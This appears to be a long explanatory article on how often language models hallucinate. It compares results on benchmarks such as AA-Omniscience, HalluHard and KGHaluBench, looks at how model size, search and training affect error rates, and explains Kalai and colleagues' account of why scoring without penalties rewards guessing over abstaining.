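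GPT-6 Astra's September score of 44 gives only an upper limit on its error rate. Correct and wrong answers cannot add up to more than 100%, so Astra answered at most 28% of the original questions wrongly, and fewer if it abstained on any. On the new questions, Claude Opus 5.5 at its max setting had a net score of 48 and an accuracy no higher than the third-place figure of 66%, so it answered at most about 18% wrongly.

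Both knowledge and abstention have improved since 2025. The leading model's error share fell from 31% for Claude 4.1 Opus to 5% for Carbon. If Carbon had Claude's hallucination rate of 48%, its error share would be about 20%, so greater knowledge accounts for roughly 11 points of the fall and more frequent abstention for roughly 15. This split is approximate because the two models answered different question sets.

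Developers' rankings by hallucination rate have also changed, so a developer's reputation for caution can be out of date within a year. In 2025, Anthropic's models had the three lowest hallucination rates, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was about three times Haiku's. In November 2026, Google's models have the two lowest rates, and Anthropic's models have the highest accuracy.

An abstention doesn't help someone who needs an answer, but it makes the remaining answers more reliable. When Carbon answers, it is wrong about 7% of the time, compared with 24% for Fable 5.1, 39% for GPT-5.5 and 46% for Claude 4.1 Opus. Counting partly correct answers would lower these rates slightly. AA-Omniscience consists of difficult specialist questions, so all four models should do better on ordinary ones.

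### Other short-answer and long-answer tests

SimpleQA Verified shows the same split between knowledge and abstention in models from 2025. Haas and colleagues' published results give an error share of about 44% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which rarely abstained, and about 16% for Claude Opus 4, which usually did.

Models that can search do far better on the original SimpleQA. Fan and colleagues cite an accuracy of 90% for GPT-4o Search Preview and 95.1% for GPT-5-thinking with web search. About 3% of the questions are faulty, so GPT-5-thinking was already close to the highest achievable score, and the remaining errors are of little use for comparing models.

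Long answers on well-documented subjects also produce low rates. OpenAI has measured false claims on LongFact, which asks for long answers about concepts and objects, and on FActScore, which asks for biographies. *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* reports rates from 0.8% to 37.7% for seven OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to the GPT-5 generation. *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* reports rates from 0.6% to 5.7%, but it leaves out GPT-4o and gpt-5-main, so the narrower range may come partly from the choice of models as well as from search.

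These are a developer's results for its own models, but the low end is plausible because, as Fan and colleagues point out, LongFact covers topics that the web documents extensively. They designed HalluHard to avoid such topics.

### How HalluHard works

HalluHard has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. One legal question concerns a mechanic on trial for assault. His witness would testify that, the night before the crime, the mechanic had said he was going to visit his mother 1,000 miles away. The model has to explain whether the court can admit this testimony.

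The research questions come from the abstracts of papers published up to 2023, so that the models could have seen them in training. Half of the papers have 5 to 30 citations, and the other half have more than 1,000. The medical questions come from guidelines that were public before 2023. The coding questions cover Python, Scala, R and Elixir, and some ask for several libraries that do a particular job.

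After the model answers, another language model reads the conversation and writes a follow-up question. It does this twice, so each conversation has three turns. Every question includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

To limit cost, Fan and colleagues used 100 of the opening questions in each of the legal, research and medical domains, and all 200 in coding. They sampled five claims from each legal, research or medical response, giving up to 1,500 claims per domain for each model.

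A separate system then checks each claim:

1. A language model extracts claims that come with a citation.
2. The system searches the web for evidence, in up to five rounds, and stops when it has enough to decide. It can open whole web pages and PDFs.
3. It selects the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words.
4. A judge model, GPT-5-mini, decides whether the reference is correct and whether the source supports the claim. If it can't decide, a model that can run its own searches takes over.

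A claim that fails either part of step 4 counts as a hallucination. Fan and colleagues give the example of a claim, with a correct reference to the paper by Wei and colleagues, that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The claim is a hallucination because the paper requires SimpleQA's answers to stay the same over time, but a checker that only confirmed the paper's existence would pass it.

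Coding answers rarely cite sources, so the judge instead checks whether the response tries to install or import a package, or call a function, that does not exist. For example, pandas, a Python library for data analysis, has no function called read_jsonl. The judge counts the whole response as a hallucination if it contains even one such error.

To test the judge, two postgraduate students spent about ten hours checking more than 120 claims from ten research responses. The judge agreed with their consensus on 97.0% of references and 87.9% of content decisions. The students agreed with each other on 92.5% of the content decisions. SAFE, an older automatic checker that uses only short extracts from search results, agreed with them on 81.8%.

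If all the judge's disagreements on content were in the same direction, they could move a rate by about 12 points. A rate of 84% would still be very high after such a shift, but the ranking of two models a few points apart could reverse. The students checked only research questions, so the judge's accuracy on law and medicine is less certain.

### HalluHard's results

The table gives hallucination rates for some of the larger models. Lower is better.

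| Model | Average | Coding | Legal | Medical | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 30.2% | 29.0% | 33.0% | 29.2% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 38.2% | 15.8% | 35.6% | 48.8% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 53.8% | 32.2% | 33.5% | 74.0% | 75.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 25.7% | 44.8% | 85.6% | 84.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.9% | 31.7% | 46.0% | 85.9% | 84.1% |
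| GPT-5-thinking | 64.8% | 41.2% | 46.9% | 83.8% | 87.3% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 76.8% | 74.6% | 55.7% | 88.1% | 88.6% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 80.1% | 61.8% | 70.0% | 95.0% | 93.5% |

The averages combine two kinds of rate, because the coding rates are per response and the others are per claim. Excluding coding, Opus 4.5's average is about 71% without search and 31% with it. HalluHard's *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard* puts the rate with search at about 30% for both Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, but the paper's average for GPT-5.2-thinking is 38.2%.

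Search brought no measurable benefit in two cases. With search, GPT-5.2-thinking's rate on legal questions rose from 33.5% to 35.6%, and Opus 4.5's rate on coding rose from 25.7% to 29.0%. These increases are not convincing evidence that search did harm, because with at most 1,500 legal claims or 600 coding responses per model, differences of two or three points could easily be due to chance. The gains in research and medicine were far too large for chance to explain.

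Fan and colleagues could compare performance with and without search for only these two models, because the judge could not open the links that Gemini returned and the open-weight models had no built-in search.

### Invented references and unsupported claims

For research questions, Fan and colleagues report separately how often the reference was wrong and how often the source did not support the claim. Subtracting the share of wrong references from the overall hallucination rate gives the share of claims that cite a real source but misreport its contents.

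| Model | Bad reference | Real source, unsupported claim | Passed both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 47.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 16.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 70.4% |

Search removed most of the bad references for both models. It also halved the share of unsupported claims about real sources for Opus 4.5, but left that share almost unchanged, at 46%, for GPT-5.2-thinking.

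Fan and colleagues think the models' choice of sources explains the difference. Claude cites encyclopedic pages more often, while GPT more often cites research papers, many of them PDFs that it cannot open from its search results. It may then have only the title and perhaps the abstract, and has to guess at the details. Claude's lower rate may therefore be due as much to easier sources as to more careful reading.

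To catch unsupported claims, readers have to open the cited paper and look for the claim, because checking that the paper exists is no longer enough. With search on, more than nine in ten references were correct for both models, but nearly half of GPT-5.2-thinking's claims that cited a correct reference were not supported by it.

### Errors carried from one turn to the next

In the three domains with citations, hallucination rates rose as conversations went on. A model generates each answer from the whole conversation so far, including its own mistakes. If its first answer to a legal question cites a case that does not exist, the model may cite that case again or build an argument on it when the user asks a follow-up question.

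Fan and colleagues found that 3% to 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn reappeared later. The judge examines each turn separately, so the same incorrect reference can count more than once. But most did not reappear, which suggests that repetition explains only part of the rise. Models can also build on an early error without citing it again, and the follow-up questions may be harder.

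In coding, the rate fell over the three turns. Those conversations tend to start with a broad request to build something, then narrow to fixing one function or handling one special case, which gives the model fewer chances to invent packages and functions.

More reasoning before answering helped some models but not others. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's error rate was 46.4% with reasoning turned off, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Opus 4.5's error rate stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every level, but it cited 1,073 different references at high effort, compared with 734 at low effort, so users had more to check.

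### Why 4% and 60% can both be true

Argon's 4% on AA-Omniscience and Opus 4.5's 60% on HalluHard have different denominators. Argon's figure is a share of the responses that were not correct, so every abstention lowers it. HalluHard counts only claims that come with a citation, so an answer of "I don't know" does not affect the rate. The closest equivalent on AA-Omniscience is the share of attempted answers that are wrong, which is about 7% for Carbon and 24% for Fable 5.1.

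HalluHard also uses a stricter definition, under which a true statement counts as a hallucination if the cited source does not support it. If a model states the correct dose of a drug but cites a guideline that does not mention the dose, the answer would count as correct on AA-Omniscience but as a hallucination on HalluHard. The share of Opus 4.5's claims that are false is therefore probably lower than 60%, but 60% is still a serious failure rate for anyone who relies on the citations.

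The difficulty of the subject and the strictness of the check can greatly change the measured error rate, even when the format is similar. Fan and colleagues note that models in the GPT-5 family reach about 1% on LongFact without search. On HalluHard, GPT-5-thinking averaged 64.8%, also without search. Both tests ask for long answers, and both count individual claims, except on HalluHard's coding questions. But LongFact asks about well-documented subjects, while many of HalluHard's questions depend on details found only in the full text of a paper or guideline.

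Answer length also matters, partly because it affects how often models abstain. AA-Omniscience uses questions with one short answer and encourages abstention. HalluHard requires an open-ended explanation with citations, so the model has to supply many specific details, and leaving out a detail instead of guessing is harder than leaving a short question unanswered.

In a smaller experiment that supports this, Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions, some about invented artworks and papers and others about real but obscure ones. The models abstained much more often than in the long conversations. They were also better at recognising invented items than at admitting ignorance about obscure real ones, so a test using only invented items would make them look more reliable than one about little-known facts.

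Both models worked without search, so search explains none of the gap between the 4% and the 60%. Turning search on removes most errors on short questions whose answers are on a web page, as the 95.1% on SimpleQA shows. But in long, cited answers about specialist sources, the better of the two models that had search still failed on about 30% of its claims.

Opus 4.5 is also roughly a year older than Argon, and the leading model's error share on AA-Omniscience fell from 31% to 5% in that time, so a newer model might do much better on HalluHard too. But Argon's 4% comes mainly from abstaining on short questions, which would help with long answers only if the model also left out details it could not support.

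## Smaller open models and the effect of size

A model's size can affect its error share in two ways. A larger model may have learned more facts, which leaves fewer questions it can get wrong. It may also guess more or less often when it lacks the answer. The evidence for the first effect is strong. Parameter count is a poor predictor of the second, because guessing rates vary so much between developers and between versions of the same model.

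### Knowledge and guessing on AA-Omniscience

Among open-weight models, accuracy on AA-Omniscience rises clearly with parameter count. At the test's launch in November 2025, the most accurate of these were Kimi K2 Thinking, with about a trillion parameters, and DeepSeek R1, with 685 billion. But Jackson and colleagues found that larger models did not consistently guess less, as measured by the hallucination rate.

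Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has less than half as many parameters as Kimi K2, but Jackson and colleagues reported that it had a higher net score than the Kimi K2 models. It guessed less, and its hallucination rate of 51% was one of the lowest at launch.

Two smaller Nvidia models, Nemotron Nano 9B V2 and Llama Nemotron Super 49B v1.5, also had higher net scores than comparable models and some larger ones. However, a small model can earn a respectable net score mainly by abstaining. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a proprietary model of undisclosed size, answered only 16% of the questions correctly, but its net score was about −6, compared with about −10 for GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting.

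### Recognising a subject and knowing its details

A model may describe a person roughly correctly but be unable to give their place of birth. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) measures these two kinds of knowledge separately. Its software picks random subjects from Wikidata, a public database of about 118 million entries, and prompts the model for an overview of around 200 words that includes three details, for example Robin Williams's occupation, place of birth and children.

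The software first compares the response with a description of the subject. If the two differ too much, it marks the subject as unrecognised. Otherwise it checks the three details against the database and counts any missing detail as wrong. Each of the 25 models answered 1,500 questions.

The five models with 8 to 32 billion parameters failed the first check, for recognition, on 55% of the questions they attempted, compared with about 12% for large proprietary models. In responses that passed, about 52% of details were wrong or missing for the small models and 27% for the large ones. The large models' rate was lower by almost four fifths for recognition failures and by about half for errors of detail.

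The comparison of details probably understates the advantage of large models, because the second check covers only the subjects each model recognised. A small model is likely to recognise the famous subjects, whose details appear more often in training text, while a large model is also tested on obscure ones.

Comparing small open models with large proprietary ones also mixes the effect of size with differences between developers. Comparisons within a model family are fairer. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published rates.

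| Model | Subject not recognised, of questions attempted | Details wrong or missing, when recognised | Details correct, of all requested | Answered anyway, of subjects not recognised or declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 52% | 18% | 49% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27% | 31% | 47% | 80% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 11% | 27% | 40% | 15% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 50% | 52% | 11% | 28% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 23% | 42% | 27% | 26% |
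| Qwen3 30B | 58% | 51% | 17% | 79% |
| Qwen3 235B | 21% | 41% | 42% | 72% |
| Kimi K2 (1,000B) | 24% | 30% | 53% | 98% |

Within each family, the larger models recognised more subjects and got more details right about the subjects they recognised. Llama 3.1 405B supplied fewer correct details overall than the 70B model only because it abstained on 38% of the questions, compared with 6% for the 70B model.

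The last column shows no such trend. The Llama models go from 49% to 80% to 15% as they get larger, and OpenAI's two open-weight gpt-oss models have almost the same percentage. The figures are approximate because a model that abstained may have known the subject. Still, the contrast between Llama 405B and Kimi K2 agrees with the result on AA-Omniscience.

A model's willingness to guess can also change from one test to another. Jackson and colleagues attributed gpt-oss-120b's poor net score to a high hallucination rate, even though their instructions encourage models to abstain. On KGHaluBench, whose questions don't include that advice, the same model abstained 39% of the time. A low abstention rate on short specialist questions may therefore not hold for other kinds of question.

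Larger models don't necessarily know more either. Qwen2.5 72B failed to recognise 55% of the subjects it attempted, no better than the average for the 8-to-32-billion group. Some of these failures may be mistakes by the grading software, which agreed with human reviewers on only 79% of recognition decisions and 88% of decisions about details. Mistakes at that rate can't explain the difference between 55% and 12%, but they could account for much of the 12%.

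Small models also make mistakes on facts they have learned. In *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations*, Ricco, Onofri and colleagues (2026) asked ten models of up to 32 billion parameters about recurring events in 2020 and 2022, and collected 150 responses to each question. The same model could give both right and wrong answers to the same question. The researchers analysed only questions with enough of both, so their study doesn't show how common this is. They also used base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions.

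### Inventing what a document does not contain

A model that is given documents needs less knowledge of its own, so testing models this way is good for studying how they make things up, separately from gaps in what they know. Roig (2026) tested 35 open-weight models with documents in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, processing 172 billion tokens (the word pieces that models read and write).

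Roig started with a database of invented people, organisations and facts, and used templates to turn it into documents. Because the database already held the correct answers, software could grade the responses without a judge model. Some questions were about facts in the documents. Others were trap questions about entities that appeared nowhere in the documents, or about details that a particular document left out, so any specific answer to them was made up.

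Unlike a closed-book test, this test requires no knowledge of the world, because a model can report that the documents do not contain the answer.

The table gives results for documents totalling about 32,000 tokens. The last column is each model's lowest rate at any temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each token.

| Model | Correct on facts in a document | Invented answers to trap questions |
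|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 15% | 47.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 40.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90% | 49.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 95% | 26.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 80% | 57.4% |
| Qwen3 4B Instruct 2507 | 88% | 25.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 82% | 27.5% |
| Qwen3 14B | 83% | 20.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 91% | 21.0% |
| GLM 4.5 | 98% | 1.2% |

Llama 3.1 70B was much better than the 8B model at finding facts, but it invented answers more often. This comparison uses best-case rates. At the temperature that gave the 70B model its highest overall accuracy, it invented answers to 53% of the trap questions.

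Roig concludes that a model's family is a better predictor of how often it invents answers than its size is. The strongest support comes from the two versions of Qwen3 4B. The later version invented answers less than half as often as the original, and about as rarely as Llama 3.1 405B. The two versions have the same number of parameters, so the difference between them must come from training.

Size may still matter. Roig describes the rates for Llama 8B and 405B as similar, but the larger model's rate is a third lower. The rate for the original Qwen3 models fell from 57% to 21% between 4 billion and 14 billion parameters, then levelled off. The test included only large models from GLM and MiniMax, the families that Roig praises most for avoiding invented answers, so their success could be due to size as well as training.

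Seven of the 35 models had rates below 10%. The smallest of these was Qwen3 Next, with 80 billion parameters. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which means it uses only some of its parameters for each token, in this case 3 billion. This makes it quick to run, but a computer still has to store all 80 billion.

Small differences in these results may be noise, because one Qwen3 model had rates of 24.0% and 21.6% on two servers with the same hardware. The gaps between the Llama models are much larger. Roig works for an AI company, Kamiwaza AI, and notes that nobody has replicated the results using another method.

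Larger models were also less likely to produce baseless code when given programming requests that could not be satisfied. *Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) tested 17 open-weight models on 270 such requests. Some were mathematically impossible, such as counting the distinct items in an endless stream with a fixed amount of memory. When the requirements were impossible or contradictory, models with up to 7 billion parameters produced baseless code for 84% of requests, compared with 32% for models with at least 80 billion. When the request named a plausible but nonexistent package or feature, the rates were 88% and 61%.

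The fall from 88% to 61% is a substantial improvement, so Dasu and colleagues go too far in concluding that larger models get better at recognising what is impossible but not what doesn't exist. But 61% is still high, and the largest model, with 671 billion parameters, invented usage instructions or code for all 22 nonexistent JavaScript and Rust packages. A model can infer from general principles that a task is impossible, but to identify a nonexistent package it would need the full list of packages or some way to detect that the name is unfamiliar.

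### Whether errors snowball faster in bigger models

In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) argues that bigger models are less reliable in long answers because their errors more readily lead to further errors. The study tested eleven open-weight models from the Qwen3, OLMo 3 and Llama 3 families, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Each model wrote long answers from memory, with its reasoning mode switched off. A Claude model split the answers into claims and checked each one against web pages.

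Chakrabarti estimated the share of unsupported claims at the start of each model's responses and how much that share rose by the end. The table gives the results for Qwen3 on LongFact++, a set of prompts on many topics. The last two columns are approximate values calculated from the two before them.

| Qwen3 model | Unsupported at the start | Relative increase | Increase in percentage points | Unsupported at the end |
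|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 63% | 14% | 9 | 72% |
| 1.7B | 38% | 49% | 19 | 57% |
| 4B | 27% | 87% | 23 | 49% |
| 8B | 21% | 97% | 20 | 42% |
| 14B | 19% | 82% | 15 | 34% |
| 32B | 11% | 153% | 17 | 28% |

The claim that reliability scales inversely with model size depends on using the relative increase in error rate from the start to the end of a response. By that measure, the 32B model deteriorates about eleven times as much as the 0.6B model. But its error rate at the end of a response is still less than half the 0.6B model's rate at the start. In percentage points, the increase is largest for the 4B model.

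A relative measure makes weak models look stable because they have little room to get worse. If 90% of a model's claims are unsupported at the start, that share can rise by at most 11% in relative terms before it reaches 100%. Chakrabarti's most striking figure is a 39-fold growth in deterioration. It matches a comparison on a set of biographies between Qwen3 1.7B, which starts at about 90%, and Qwen3 32B, which starts at 14%. Straight-line estimates in the paper's appendix show increases of 7 percentage points for the smaller model and 22 for the larger, about a threefold difference.

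The evidence that one error leads to another has the same problem. Chakrabarti looked at responses with both supported and unsupported claims, to exclude topics a model knew nothing about.

| Qwen3 model | Next claim unsupported, after a supported claim | Next claim unsupported, after an unsupported claim | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 74% | 80% | 1.08 | 6 points |
| 1.7B | 48% | 68% | 1.40 | 20 points |
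| 4B | 39% | 60% | 1.54 | 21 points |
| 8B | 29% | 50% | 1.71 | 21 points |

The ratio rises with size mostly because larger models make fewer errors after a supported claim. From 1.7 billion parameters upwards, an unsupported claim adds about 20 percentage points to the chance that the next one will be unsupported. After an error, the 8B model is still less likely than the smaller ones to make another. The rise is less regular at other settings. In a smaller test without random token sampling, for example, the ratio was 2.14 for the 4B model and 1.79 for the 14B model.

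Another of Chakrabarti's experiments gives better evidence that errors build on one another. A larger model from the same family ran alongside the one being tested. Where the two diverged sharply, software made their disagreement vary less across possible next tokens, without changing its average. This cut unsupported claims in the rest of the response by 35% to 74% across six models. The result suggests that many later errors depend on earlier choices in the response, but it doesn't mean that the larger models are less reliable overall.

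The title therefore overstates the evidence. Larger models made fewer errors throughout their responses, but their errors became proportionally more common towards the end. Someone who checks only the first few claims in a long answer from Qwen3 32B would probably overestimate its accuracy. The exact rates are less certain, because no human checked the Claude model's judgements.

### Search and the gap between sizes

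OpenAI's GPT-5 family includes models of different sizes, which can be compared with and without search. OpenAI doesn't publish their parameter counts, but the names suggest that gpt-5-thinking is the largest and nano the smallest. The first figure in each cell comes from OpenAI's chart without browsing, and the second from its chart with browsing. The figures were matched to the models by the order of the charts' legends.

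| Model | LongFact, concepts | LongFact, objects | FActScore, biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 1.1% → 0.7% | 1.4% → 0.8% | 3.7% → 1.0% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 0.9% → 0.6% | 1.8% → 0.8% | 3.7% → 1.0% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 0.9% → 0.9% | 3.1% → 1.9% | 7.8% → 2.1% |

Search reduced the gap in error rates between nano and the largest model on biographies from 4.1 points to 1.1, but nano's rate was about twice as high with or without search. On LongFact's questions about objects, the gap narrowed from 1.7 points to 1.1, while the ratio between the two rates rose slightly. On its questions about concepts, there was no meaningful gap even before search was added. The mini model matched the largest one on nearly every measure, even without search.

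Search removes most of the errors that a smaller model makes from memory on well-documented subjects. The smaller model may still make more mistakes than a larger one with the same tools, because it has to choose suitable search terms and read the results accurately. The gap is likely to be larger on more specialised questions, since even much larger models with search had hallucination rates of 30% or more on HalluHard.

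These models are proprietary, and open-weight models of a similar size may not do as well. Nano's rates aren't directly comparable with Qwen3's on LongFact++, because the prompts and claim-checking methods differed.

### What to expect from a model of 8 to 30 billion parameters

The ranges below cover models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, most of them released in 2024 or 2025. Newer models may do better.

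| Task | Models | What went wrong | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers from memory on varied topics (LongFact++) | 5 | Unsupported claims | 25–39% |
| Biographies from memory (FActScore) | 5 | Unsupported claims | 24–53% |
| Long answers from memory about subjects from real chatbot conversations | 5 | Unsupported claims | 58–64% |
| Overviews of random Wikidata subjects from memory | 5 | Attempted responses that did not match the subject | 44–62% |
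| Questions about information missing from supplied documents | 9 Qwen and Llama models | Invented answers | 21–40% |

When such a model writes long answers from memory, roughly a quarter to three fifths of its claims are likely to lack support. The rate depends heavily on how well known the subject is. Routine questions about familiar subjects should produce fewer errors than trap questions or questions about random database entries, which are deliberately difficult.

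The figures in the first three rows come from Chakrabarti's study, in which the models ran with reasoning off and at a temperature of 1, a fairly random setting. Turning reasoning on or lowering the temperature could change these figures. A prompt that invites the model to abstain may reduce errors, but some models will still guess.

The choice of model can matter more than a few billion extra parameters. On the biographies, Llama 3.1 8B had a lower rate of unsupported claims (24%) than Qwen3 32B (35%). On LongFact++, Llama had the higher rate, at 39% compared with 25% for Qwen. Models are therefore best compared on questions similar to the ones they will have to answer.

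When asked about supplied documents, the Qwen and Llama models in this range answered 67% to 91% of questions correctly if the answer was in a single document. They did worse with more text. As the text grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, Qwen3 30B's overall accuracy fell from 78% to 70%, and Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 54% to 44%. It is safer to give a small model a few relevant pages than a whole archive, even if the archive fits within the model's advertised limit.

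Many users set the temperature to zero to get consistent answers. Roig found that this setting gave the highest overall accuracy in 60% of the configurations tested but made models more likely to get stuck repeating themselves. With 128,000 tokens of documents, 14% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses ran until they reached the length limit at a temperature of zero, compared with 2% at a temperature of 1.

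A model with 30 billion parameters needs about 60 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter, so people who run one at home often compress it. Roig tested Qwen3 235B at full precision and in a compressed version that uses about one byte per parameter. Compression lowered its overall accuracy from 90.2% to 88.5% and raised its lowest rate of invention from 19.8% to 23.3%. These differences are close to the variation between servers. Stronger compression, which is common on home computers, may do more damage.

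Running an open-weight model also gives the user access to its internal activations, which some monitors use to detect errors.

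## Why models still answer wrongly instead of abstaining

How often a model guesses seems to depend more on its training than on its size. In September 2025, Adam Tauman Kalai, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang of OpenAI and Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech published a mathematical explanation of how training leads models to answer wrongly.

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents, which produces a base model. In post-training, developers adjust the base model to follow instructions and answer questions. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining leads models to make false statements even if every document is accurate, and that post-training fails to stop this because most tests reward guessing.

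### Why pretraining produces errors

Writing only true statements is at least as hard as telling true statements from false ones, because the writer has to reject every false statement it could have produced. Kalai and colleagues express this as an inequality.

They imagine a test that mixes true statements from the training text with plausible false ones picked at random, half of each. Any base model can take this test. If it gives a statement a probability above 1 ÷ F, where F is the number of plausible false statements, it accepts the statement as true. Otherwise it rejects it. Then:

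error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − T ÷ F − δ

The error rate is the share of the model's own output that is false, and T is the number of true statements. The last term, δ, measures calibration, or how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Here δ is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and their total probability in the training text.

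The proof takes four steps:

1. Suppose the model wrongly rejects a share a of the true statements and wrongly accepts a share b of the false ones. The test has half of each, so the misjudgement rate is (a + b) ÷ 2.
2. Each false statement that the model accepts has a probability above 1 ÷ F. There are b × F of these statements, so together they make up at least b of the model's output.
3. The rejected true statements have a total probability of a in the training text. A calibrated model gives about the same total to everything it rejects, with a discrepancy of at most δ.
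4. True statements account for at most T ÷ F of that total, because each has a probability of at most 1 ÷ F. The rest, at least a − T ÷ F − δ, goes to false statements.

Adding the results of steps 2 and 4 gives the inequality. If a model misjudges 10% of the statements, its rate of false output is therefore at least 20% minus the two correction terms.

The result depends on those terms being small. T ÷ F is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right, as with dates. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ should also be small after pretraining. If it were large, scaling the probabilities of all accepted statements up or down by one factor would improve the model's predictions, and pretraining tends to make such easy improvements. This fits OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, in which the base model was well calibrated and became less so after post-training.

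The proof also assumes that the training text contains no errors. Real text contains many, which would probably make the error rate higher.

Some wrong answers come from a weakness in the model rather than from missing facts. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. Models read text in chunks such as "D/EEP/SEE/K", which hides the individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spelled the word out and counted one D. A better model can avoid this kind of error, but no model can work out an arbitrary fact it has never seen.

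### Facts that appear only once

Birthdays are arbitrary in this sense because nothing else about a person reveals the date. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

For facts like birthdays, Kalai and colleagues tie the error rate to the singleton rate, which is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data divided by the number of training examples. If the singleton rate for birthdays is 20%, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

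The singleton rate estimates how much is missing from the training data, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose the data mentions birthdays 1,000 times, with 16 mentions for each of 50 famous people and one mention for each of 200 others. Those 200 single mentions make the singleton rate 20%, so there is about a 20% chance that the next mention from the same source would concern someone not in the data. The model may well have memorised the birthdays it saw once, but it has no basis for choosing among 365 dates for someone it never saw, so a guess will nearly always be wrong.

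In this example, 80% of the people appear only once, although the singleton rate is 20%. The bound on errors assumes that questions come up in the same proportions as in the training text, where famous people dominate. Someone who asks mostly about obscure people should expect more errors.

The full bound for N training examples, which holds with at least 99% probability, is:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2 ÷ (wrong answers per question) − (35 + 6 ln N) ÷ √N − δ

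With 364 wrong dates per person, the second term is about half a percentage point. The third is about 12 points for a million examples and half a point for a billion. If δ is negligible, a singleton rate of 20% therefore implies an error rate of at least about 7.7% with a million examples and at least about 19% with a billion.

Obituaries state dates of birth and seldom say they are unknown, so a base model that imitates such text will supply a date even for an unfamiliar name. If it abstained on unfamiliar names instead, it would avoid these errors, but its miscalibration, δ, would rise to about 20% and the bound would fall to zero. Kalai and colleagues therefore describe hallucination as inevitable only for base models. Post-training can sacrifice this calibration, and Vempala, who wrote the paper with OpenAI's researchers, said in a talk that it could in principle reduce hallucinations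 to zero.

### Why tests reward guessing

Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular tests gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, rates responses on a scale, but under its instructions, an abstention may still score lower than a passable response containing a hallucination. Developers who train models to do well on such tests also train them to guess. The same applies to models with search when the search finds no clear answer.

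Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and scoring it to match. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t ÷ (1 − t) points. If the model's confidence is c, its expected score from answering is:

c − (1 − c) × t ÷ (1 − t) = (c − t) ÷ (1 − t)

Answering raises a model's expected score only when its confidence, c, exceeds the threshold, t. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%. The paper prints 2 points for 75%, but that penalty corresponds to a threshold of about 67%.

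AA-Omniscience's net score adds one point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer, so answering raises a model's expected score whenever it has a better than even chance of being right. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model faces 100 questions and is 60% confident of its answer to each. If it answers them all, it gets 60 right and 40 wrong, for a score of +20, compared with 0 if it abstains throughout. Even a perfectly calibrated model can therefore get a good net score while giving many wrong answers.

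The threshold also determines how many correct answers the user loses. In the next example, a perfectly calibrated model is 95% confident on 40 questions, 70% confident on 30 and 30% confident on the last 30.

| Model answers if confidence exceeds | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Score, no penalty | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68 | 32 | 0 | 68 | 36 | −220 |
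| 50% | 59 | 11 | 30 | 59 | 48 | −40 |
| 90% | 38 | 2 | 60 | 38 | 36 | 20 |

Raising the threshold from 0% to 50% removes 21 errors and loses 9 correct answers. Raising it to 90% removes 9 more errors but loses 21 more correct answers. Each threshold scores highest under the penalty for wrong answers that matches it, so a ranking with no penalty favours the model with the 0% threshold, which makes 32 errors.

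Hallucination researchers had used penalties for wrong answers before. Kalai and colleagues want test makers to state the confidence threshold in the instructions and to add penalties to the main tests of ability, such as the programming test SWE-bench, instead of creating more hallucination tests.

Telling models that wrong answers are penalized may not be enough to make them abstain if developers have already trained them to guess. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) reports that frontier models typically abstained less than 1% of the time while getting more than 10% of answers wrong, and that they rarely abstained even when a wrong answer lost them 100 points. If a correct answer earns one point and abstaining earns none, answering improves the expected score only above about 99% confidence. A model that answers everything and gets 10% wrong would have a net loss of 910 points per 100 questions.

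Some newer models do abstain when a test encourages it, as Gemini 4 Carbon's results on AA-Omniscience suggest.

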